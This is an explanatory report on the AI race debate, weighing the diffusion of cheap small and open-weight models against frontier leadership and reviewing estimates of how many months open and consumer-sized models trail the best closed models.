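# Does spreading small AI models matter more than leading the frontier? The argument and the evidence on how fast small models catch up

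## What is the claim that spreading small models decides the AI race?

The "AI race" is the contest among companies and countries, chiefly the United States and China, to lead in artificial intelligence. Much of the money goes into building the most capable model. A rival view is that wide use matters more, and that whoever gets cheap, good-enough models into the most offices, factories and phones will come out ahead, even if somebody else's model scores higher.

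That view reached the headlines in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American systems, and promised to let anyone download it. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described a worry in Silicon Valley that building the smartest models "may no longer be enough to win". But people who make the argument mean different things by "small" and "win", so some terms need defining first.

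### How developers build, run and test a model

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which today ranges from a few billion to a few trillion.

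Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on that adjustment, is separate from the number of parameters, because a developer can train the same parameters briefly or at length. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. It guesses that o1, the OpenAI model that R1 approached on some tests, took ten times as many. Better algorithms and data can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so researchers also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by those gains.

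Model size matters to the argument about spread because smaller models cost less to run. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference, which means running the finished model, with every token, and that cost rises with the number of parameters used. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, estimates that running a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and arithmetic as running one with 7 billion.

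To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Most cap the score at 100%, so scores near the top understate real differences. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete jobs by typing commands into a computer, the table in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives Kimi K3 88.3%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 88.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the same table has Fable 5 ahead of K3 by almost ten points when neither uses tools. Whether K3 had "caught up" in July therefore depends on the test. Developers can also train on public questions, so some testers keep their benchmark questions private. Others, including Epoch AI, statistically combine many tests into one capability index per model.

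A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Developers sometimes hold their strongest models back, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so comparisons normally use the best publicly available models. Any clearly weaker model is sub-frontier, whatever its size. Its lag is the number of months since a frontier model first reached its level.

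One common measure has no ceiling. The research organisation METR times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. In one form the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A two-hour horizon thus describes the difficulty of the work. It does not mean that the AI works alone for two hours, and in fact it usually finishes much faster than a person. The figures are also rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) reported 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval running from under 2 hours to over 20, and METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable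 on its present tasks.

### Size, openness, budget and country

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, because most of the network is divided into 896 blocks and only 16 are used each time, but the computer must still keep all 2.8 trillion in memory. Moonshot stores each parameter in four bits, so the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes, so K3 would need about forty of them. NVIDIA (2026) lists eight of its GB300 data-centre chips as the test hardware.

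A small model runs on one consumer computer. Belcak and colleagues (2025) set the upper limit at roughly 10 billion parameters, and *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) uses the same limit. A good gaming card can run somewhat larger models. The weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B take 28.8 gibibytes at eight bits per parameter, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), and four-bit storage would roughly halve that.

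K3 is nonetheless an open-weight model. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), and anyone with enough hardware can now run and modify them. But an open-weight model need not be small or cheap. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) does not describe as a discount. Smaller models can also be closed. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than their full-size versions, and OpenAI keeps the weights of both private.

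Training budget is a third distinction, separate from a developer's country and whether its models are open. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, by Epoch AI's count. Developers short of compute overlap a good deal today with Chinese developers and with open ones, but Epoch AI warns against treating these groups as the same, because chip supply and company policy can change. Meta's chief executive published an essay praising open models in July 2024, and the company later moved towards closed ones.

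A company's country does not determine whether it releases open models. The American companies Nvidia and Thinking Machines, a startup, publish open weights, while China's Alibaba has lately leaned towards closed releases.

Larger models tend to be more capable, but size does not fully determine ability. Scores on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, rise with parameter count across nine open-weight models (a correlation of 0.82). Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro beats K3 by 3.5 points at the same size, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscores three models with roughly a trillion parameters, though it has only about half as many. Despite its name, Flash is still too large to fit on a home computer. Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model but not a small one, so its results do not show that small models are catching up.

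### The argument in its strongest form

Few people state the whole case in one place. Assembled from its various advocates, it has four premises:

1. Smaller and cheaper models soon match what the frontier could do a short while before.
2. Models at that level are good enough for most valuable work.
3. The frontier will not pull away for good.
4. Advantage goes to whoever uses AI most widely.

In this argument, small models catch up by matching an earlier frontier while the leaders move on. The AI researcher Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, points to reports that open-weight models running on modest home hardware are now nearly as useful for coding as the closed frontier models of late 2025. It is an empirical question how long the lag is, and whether it is the same for a laptop model as for a very large model like K3.

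One premise is that small models are good enough for most work. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Belcak and colleagues make a narrower claim about software agents, programs that use a model to carry out a job in many steps. They argue that agents mostly repeat a few simple operations that a small model can do, though they would still use a large one for open-ended reasoning or conversation. Raffel draws a comparison with air travel, where supersonic airliners proved possible but too expensive for the hours they saved. The weak point in this premise is that the hardest 5% of queries might account for far more than 5% of the value.

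Published research, engineers who change employers, industrial espionage and smuggled chips could all keep the frontier within reach, according to *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*, a ChinaTalk essay from the Biden years. Raffel adds rising cost as a reason, since each further step in scale takes a much larger investment. In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that the rivalry among five American developers made the fear of one frontier model dominating all the others look far-fetched. He allowed that this could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

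A steady lag would not be quite enough here, because when progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in what the models can do. If time horizons double every eight months, a developer eight months behind has half the leader's horizon. If they double every four months, the same lag leaves it with a quarter.

The last premise concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, people and countries. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, gave the standard version to the US Senate in *Winning the AI race* (Smith, 2025). General-purpose technologies such as electricity change nearly every industry, and Smith said the country that uses one "the most broadly and quickly will benefit the most", whoever invented it. But he also wanted America to win the race to innovate. The example of electricity doesn't show that the models must be small, open or home-made,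 since a country could spread AI widely by renting frontier models from abroad. The reasons for spreading cheap, second-rank models instead come only from the first three premises.

### Three meanings of winning

Some officials define winning the AI race as market share. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said of the race with China that "the metric is market share". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) explains that he meant the share of the world that runs on American chips, models and applications. Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* quotes Sacks as saying that if American companies hold, say, 80% of the market in five years, "it means we won".

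For others, the AI race is about national power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that technologies like AI shift the balance between states over decades, as whole economies and armies adopt them.

A third group, which includes Anthropic, takes winning the race to mean control over dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that if a Chinese developer had been first to build a model equal to Mythos Preview, Beijing would have had first use of a system that finds software flaws and chains them together on its own. Anthropic also counts adoption at home and sales abroad as parts of the competition, but ranks model capability above both.

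Suppose an American hospital installs Kimi K3 on its own Nvidia servers. By Krishnan's measure, the model counts for China and the chips for the United States. By Ding's, the United States gains if the hospital gets more done. By Anthropic's, the harm came earlier, when Moonshot published the weights, because any user can now remove whatever safeguards they contain. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT's FutureTech group, describes a similar trade-off in the slides for *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. A few companies or countries dominate if only big models have advanced abilities, but if small models have them too, cybercriminals get better tools along with poorer countries.

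Politicians switch between these meanings. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks was alarmed by Kimi K3's place on benchmarks, which measure capability, not market share.

### The case for the frontier

The opposing view is that a lead in AI compounds. A company with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more improvements to its algorithms, which let it get more out of its chips. Its models then take over part of the research on their successors, which speeds up the process. Anthropic argues on these grounds that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, if Washington also closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from copying American models. Anthropic sells frontier models, so the forecast suits it, much as cheap models everywhere would suit a chipmaker like Nvidia, but that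 doesn't make the argument wrong. How strongly AI speeds up AI research is still an open question. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks talk of an unassailable advantage from self-improving AI is "overblown", but in *What comes next with open models* he still expects the gap between open and closed models to grow.

Some rewards may also go only to the best model. Lambert's example in Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* is programming with AI agents, where people who depend on the tools for their living will pay much more for slightly better ones. Lambert would pay $2,000 a month. In cybersecurity the reward may come from being first, since whoever first has a model that finds a flaw can exploit or repair it before others know it exists. Anthropic thinks a state could deploy such capabilities in weeks. Ding answers that armies took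 decades to integrate electricity.

Small models also depend on large ones. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is among the cheapest ways to catch up. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. The leading companies could respond by keeping their strongest models for themselves or for chosen customers, which would leave developers further back with weaker outputs to train on.

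## How far behind the frontier are the best open-weight models?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, in April 2026, along with test results that put it about two months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the same model that month and found a lag of about eight months. When CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's tests, it got the same result, but the two had chosen largely different sets of tests.

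Other estimates from 2026 range from a little over two months to ten. They differ because they are based on different tests and on different ways of converting a test score into months.

### From a score to a number of months

The basic method is to pick a score on a test, say 50%, and count the days from when a closed model first reaches it to when an open-weight model does. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model built to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024, and it reached several such scores on several tests. DeepSeek's R1 reached the same scores on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later.

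In the spring of 2026, a group of researchers measured this lag on 17 benchmarks, with a mark at every five percentage points on most of them. If a new open model raises the best open score from 20% to 45%, it passes low marks that closed models reached long ago as well as higher ones they reached recently, and the old marks raise the average lag. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, closed a gap of about ten months at one mark on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The researchers accept that the model as a whole was not that far behind.

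Researchers have to choose whether to plot a lag at its start date or its end date. If they plot the 4.3-month lag at January 2025, when R1 came out, it is a backward-looking gap, meaning the time since a closed model first performed as well as R1. If they plot it at September 2024, it is a forward-looking gap, meaning the time open developers would need to match the best closed model available then.

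People usually want to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that yet. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on 3 December 2026, and no open model had matched it. A chart of these forward-looking gaps also misleads near its right-hand edge. Among closed models from the past few months, only those that open models matched quickly have a measured gap, so the lag seems to collapse as the chart nears the present. For this reason, the 17-benchmark study uses a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now. The two measures give the same number when the gap is steady, but when it is growing, the backward-looking figure underestimates how long users of open models will wait for what the leaders have now.

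A backward-looking lag also grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. By that count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December, the same model was 93 days behind.

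So the lag averaged over all days is higher than the lag measured on release days. Suppose open developers release a new best model every three months, and each is three months behind the frontier when it comes out. The lag grows from three months to six before the next release resets it, so it averages 4.5 months.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Any single test says little about a model in general, so testers combine them. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version, with one number for each:

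p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and p is the probability that the model solves the task. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, x is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while CAISI infers it from which models pass and which fail.

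The useful property appears when one switches from probabilities to odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The better model therefore has the same odds advantage on every task, easy or hard, so one number describes the gap.

CAISI reports capability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by roughly three. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On the standard Elo scale a difference of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400), so for 460 points the factor is 10^1.15, or about 14. (Using CAISI's rounded "three" gives about 12.5.)

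With fourteen times the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5's lead in success rate depends on how hard the task is. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's predicted success rate is 93%. It is about 61% where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, and 99.6% where V4 Pro succeeds 95% of the time. A test full of easy tasks therefore hides nearly all of the difference.

CAISI fitted the scale to 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields. It then drew straight trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models, and the Chinese line trails by about eight months. The comparison is between countries, but V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, is open-weight. Some of the scores behind its rating, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison:

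| Test | Questions held out? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Yes, mostly | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | No | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | No | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience, expert science problems | No | 79% | 72% | 74% |
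| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science questions | No | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, competition mathematics | No | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on FrontierScience, nearly ties it on GPQA-Diamond, and trails badly in the top three rows of the table. Item response theory with a single θ averages these uneven results into one score, so V4 Pro's 800, against 999 for Opus 4.6, depends on how much weight each field gets. Someone who tested only science and mathematics would judge the two models equal, which is close to what the tests DeepSeek chose showed.

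CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which makes it harder to accuse it of picking the ones V4 Pro failed. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, as developers generally do.

### Three months, four months or eight

Epoch AI's capability index works on a similar principle, with an estimated difficulty for each benchmark. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, the units are a convention. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with another model's.

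In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in score was about seven points. The lag varied a good deal, and for part of 2024 there was none, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no model beat them until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

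For 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and eight points on its index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening, but the evidence for that is thin, because four months lies well inside the earlier estimate's interval and Epoch AI had changed its method in between. The earlier figure averaged the lag across score levels, while the newer one averages it across days, using the best open model available on each date. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the October 2025 data and about 147 in the 2026 data, while GPT-5 stayed at 150.

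The four-month lag also seems short for an eight-point gap. Epoch AI compares that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If the frontier took that long to gain eight points, a model eight points lower would seem to be about eight months behind.

Two features of Epoch AI's method explain most of the difference. First, Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an earlier leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of random resamples of the benchmark data. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. Second, the frontier rises in steps, and Epoch AI measures the lag of an open model that scores just above a former leader from the end of that leader's time on top, not the start. CAISI uses straight trend lines, which don't shorten the lag in this way. A lag measured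 along a trend line through Epoch AI's own scores would probably be closer to CAISI's eight months than to four.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model of April 2026, a score of 151.6 with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Comparing models on the same resampled data reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a lag of "four months" calculated from such scores is still a rough figure.

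One study measured the lag on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. Across about 110 data points, the best open models were four to six months behind the frontier on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets have no tests in common, so the shared trend is probably not caused by the design of any one test.

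Some of the data are weak. Developers reported many of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves, and not every tester had run every important model. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, first judged which scores to count, and the researchers overruled it in several cases, each time to include a data point it had left out. Since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, the lag is almost the same if only Chinese open models are counted. Before that, Chinese models were further behind than open models in general.

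METR's time horizons give a shorter lag than the other private tests. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, fitted curves to METR's data in September 2026 and found a lag of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also calculated that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about a year. But Mozilla estimates that closed models already have horizons of 8 to 12 hours, close to METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement, so few further doublings could be measured. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

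The most recent estimate is Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. It puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the frontier at release, DeepSeek R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon's Ergo 175. The R1 figure matches the stopwatch's because both count from o1-preview. K3's weights came out 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. In Moonshot's own table, however, K3 tied on Terminal-Bench with a later model, Claude Fable 5, which came out in June.

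On Raschka's list, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on 3 December with a score of 337, and Ergo led the American ones with 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score 177 days earlier, so the best American open model was about six months behind the frontier. The best Chinese one was about three months behind. None of these models runs on a home computer, and the open models that do are further behind. The lag is also longer on cybersecurity tests, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months.

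### The forecast that the gap would close on 3 December 2026

On 22 June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, published a prediction titled *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). Dborin used the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models. For each month, Dborin calculated how much earlier the closed frontier had reached the best open model's score. This gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026.

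Dborin did not believe the fall in the lag on Artificial Analysis's headline index. The firm supplies 18 measures, so Dborin calculated the lag on each and averaged the results. The average stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. Much of the fall in the headline lag came from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind on the firm's measure to a month or two. On most of the other measures, the gap had grown moderately.

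On the day the lag was predicted to reach zero, Raschka measured it at 93 days, or about 3.1 months. Raschka and Dborin used different indexes from the same firm, so their numbers are not strictly comparable. But a third person had run much the same calculation as Dborin's, on the same index and in the same month. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a lag of 3.4 months for the best open model of June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored level with GPT-5.4. The lag seems to have hardly changed over the half-year in which it was predicted to fall to zero, although by Raschka's count it dipped to 64 days in early November.

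Extending the straight-line trend would have put open models ahead of closed ones around Christmas, because a straight line through a shrinking gap always reaches zero and then turns negative. This method assumes that catching up gets no harder as the gap narrows. The coding result gives a reason to doubt that, since open developers have already closed 13 of the 15 months on coding and cannot gain another 13 there.

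The flat five-month line also has flaws. Four of the 18 measures are composites that Artificial Analysis builds from other tests, some of which are also listed separately. Others are old tests, such as the MATH-500 set of competition problems, on which the best models now score close to the maximum. Once open-weight and frontier models both score that high, a test can still show old gaps between them but not a new one.

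### Why the same model gets different lags

Several groups estimated how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the frontier. Its developer's figures implied two months. On the Artificial Analysis headline index of the time, it tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model released 2.2 months earlier. That was the smallest gap between open and closed models recorded on that index. CAISI estimated eight months.

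The main suspected cause is contamination, in which public test questions end up in training data, either because developers failed to filter them out or because they deliberately trained on them. A model can then score well without being able to do new tasks of the same kind. CAISI's table is consistent with this. V4 Pro came within a few points of Opus 4.6 on the public science, mathematics and coding tests but fell 16 or 17 points short on the two held-out ones. The difference between lags of four to six months and eight to ten months on the 17 benchmarks is also consistent with contamination. However, contamination would shorten the apparent lag only if open developers train on public tests more than closed ones do, which Epoch AI thinks is plausible.

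But the private tests also differ from the public ones in kind. PortBench requires a model to carry out a long programming job, and ARC-AGI-2 consists of unfamiliar puzzles, while GPQA-Diamond tests knowledge. Of the 17 benchmarks, the three that measure general reasoning are all private. Open models may be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks, whether or not anyone has seen the questions. V4 Pro's poor results on the hacking challenges in CAISI's suite suggest this, because CAISI drew those challenges from a public platform. The two explanations have much the same implication for someone with new work to give a model, because new work resembles the private tests more than the public ones.

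Open models' lag on private tests may be shorter than it looks. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and closed developers may have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers sent them to the developers' servers. Either would help closed models reach a given score earlier. The first model to reach a score is also often one that got lucky, and testers run more versions of closed models, which gives those models more chances to be first.

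To keep their private questions secret, several testers run Chinese models through outside companies instead of the developers' own servers. These companies' setups sometimes make a model perform slightly worse. That cannot explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on data-centre chips it rented itself and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond.

Self-reported scores are a bigger problem for older models than for recent ones, so the early part of any trend from 2023 to today rests on weaker evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, about 70% of the scores in the 17-benchmark data came from developers' own reports, and developers gave their models different numbers of worked examples before the test.

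The scale used to compare models can also change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists eight versions of the firm's headline index between June and November 2026. Version 5.0, in October, removed four tests, added three and replaced a set of physics problems with a harder selection. Tests that were not in the previous version now carry 40% of the weight. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had doubled the share of private test sets to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game. Version 5.0 was the first to be built mostly on private data.

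If open models do worse on private questions, a change like that widens the measured gap without any model getting better or worse. Differences between headline scores from before and after October 2026 partly reflect the revision. According to Globaia, the firm also re-scored only the newest models for version 5, so Globaia moved its chart of the race since 2023 to Epoch AI's index.

Raschka avoided the problem by using another of the firm's measures, the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* defines it as an item response theory estimate across the firm's evaluations. The method suits a changing set of tests because it can compare models that took different tests, provided that enough models took both the old tests and the new ones. It does not correct for contamination. If the public tests overstate the ability of open models, the Progress Index does too, and Raschka's 93 days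 is probably a low estimate.

Two composite indexes can disagree by months about how far the same model lagged at release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, a lag of 9.8 months, the longest on its chart, because V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index rates V3 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model better than Opus that came out in June 2024, so the lag on that index is about six months at most.

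Some sources measure the gap in percentage points instead of months. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla figures that put closed models 8.04 points ahead in January 2024, half a point ahead that August, nearly level in February 2025 after DeepSeek R1, and 3.3 points ahead by July 2026. This trend matches the 17-benchmark result, including the low point at R1. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because a percentage point represents a bigger improvement near the top of a test. In terms of odds, going from 95% to 98% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 70%.

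A short lag on tests also doesn't guarantee that people can use an open model for the same work as a frontier model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model that had brought the gap close to zero on Mozilla's figures. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, open models became far more useful while the measured lag, if anything, grew. A model's absolute ability matters to its users as well as its distance from the leader.

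At the end of 2026, a fair estimate is that the best open-weight model trails the frontier by about three months on a broad mix of tests. For tasks its developers could not have practised on, a better estimate is eight to ten months, the lag measured on private tests. Those measurements date from the spring, before Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and the lag may have shortened since.

### Models that the public cannot use

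All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available, although its developer had it earlier. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, with test results, and opened it to outside programmers on 16 April 2025. The lag for an open model that matched o3 would be almost four months longer if measured from the announcement, and longer still if measured from the end of training. The estimates leave out models held back from the public, as Claude Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public test results, and it gives unreleased models as one reason its four-month estimate may be too short. Raschka gives the same warning about the 93-day estimate.

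Open developers also have finished models that they have not yet published, so the correction is the closed developers' release delay minus the open developers' delay. It is probably positive, because a closed developer has commercial and safety reasons to wait, while a company that gives its weights away gains little by waiting, though it also has to test a model before release.

The lag between open models and the best publicly available ones can therefore shrink even if open models improve no faster. If the leading companies keep their best systems private for longer, the public frontier advances more slowly and open developers appear to catch up. A company choosing software can ignore this because it can only buy what is on sale, but it matters a great deal for working out who will first have a model that finds flaws in other people's software, since the developer has that model from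 the day training ends.

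## How far behind are models small enough to run on one computer?

The open-weight models that trail the frontier by about three months are far too big for a home computer, so their lag is a poor guide to what a laptop or gaming PC can do. In the most careful measurement for small models, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

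### What fits on one graphics card

Epoch AI counted a model as small enough if it could run within the memory of one graphics card. That memory has to hold the model's weights, a cache of the text so far that the model uses to produce each new token, and some software overhead. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, or 29.8 gibibytes (GiB). Epoch AI set aside 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GiB for overhead, which leaves about 21 GiB for the weights. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of four-bit storage, that is enough for roughly 40 billion parameters. The limit for the previous card, the RTX 4090, was 28 billion.

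The limit is too high for long tasks, because the cache grows with the text and reasoning models write a lot before they answer. Some already averaged 20,000 tokens in 2025. At that length the cache takes about 15 GiB, which by the same arithmetic leaves room on the card for only about 25 billion parameters. But developers can shrink the cache, and users who accept slower or slightly worse output can fit larger models.

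Epoch AI then fitted one straight line through the scores of the best small open models and another through those of the best models of any kind, and averaged the distance between the lines in months. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and 7.4 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The index included both exams, so the three figures are not independent. On LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the lag was 12.4 months. Small models were gaining 125 points a year there, compared with 80 for the frontier.

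In Epoch AI's data, for example, OpenAI's o1 came out on 5 December 2024 and scored 52 on the index. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has about 31 billion parameters, scored 53 and came out 236 days (nearly eight months) after o1. The lag is six months if counted from o3-mini, which came out at the end of January 2025 and was the first closed model to score at least 53.

Qwen still trailed o1 on some measures. It scored 71% to o1's 75% on GPQA-Diamond and 81% to 84% on MMLU-Pro, and it was 16 points lower on LM Arena. The frontier had also moved well past o1 by then. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, already scored 68 on the index, and GPT-5 reached 69 about a week after Qwen's release.

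### Small models that do well on one test

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In its data, the lag for Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 15 billion parameters, depends heavily on the measure. Phi-4 scored 57.5% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, only three months after the first closed model to do as well, but on LM Arena it ranked below the GPT-4 of June 2023, which puts it at least 18 months behind.

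Google's Gemma 3 27B had the opposite profile in March 2025, when it was less than five months behind on LM Arena but more than a year behind on GPQA-Diamond. These gaps don't prove that either company trained on test questions, since Microsoft may have cared more about science and Google about conversation. But a buyer who saw only the better result for either model would have underestimated its lag by most of a year.

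### Whether the lag has held in 2026

Epoch AI's list of its work on *Open-weight models* shows no repeat of the study up to November 2026, and its data end before Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8. Published scores for those models allow a rough update:

| Small model | Released | Index | Closed model at about that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | July 2025 | Artificial Analysis | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
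| Qwen 3.5 Flash (35 billion parameters) | February 2026 | Epoch AI | o3, April 2025 | 10 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | Artificial Analysis | GPT-5 at low effort, August 2025 | 8 months |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5 to 6 months |

The Qwen 3.5 figure is the least certain. Epoch AI scores the version on Alibaba's servers at 144.9 on its capability index, with an interval from 141.0 to 151.4. The scores of both o3-mini, from January 2025, and GPT-5, from August 2025, fall within that interval, so the lag could be anywhere from under seven months to almost thirteen.

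The Gemma figure comes from an April comparison by Artificial Analysis. According to HyperAI's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*, Gemma 4 31B scored 39, about the same as GPT-5 set to reason only briefly. Qwen 3.5 27B scored 42, the same as GPT-5 at medium effort. A closed model may have reached either score before GPT-5 did, so Gemma's eight-month lag is a minimum.

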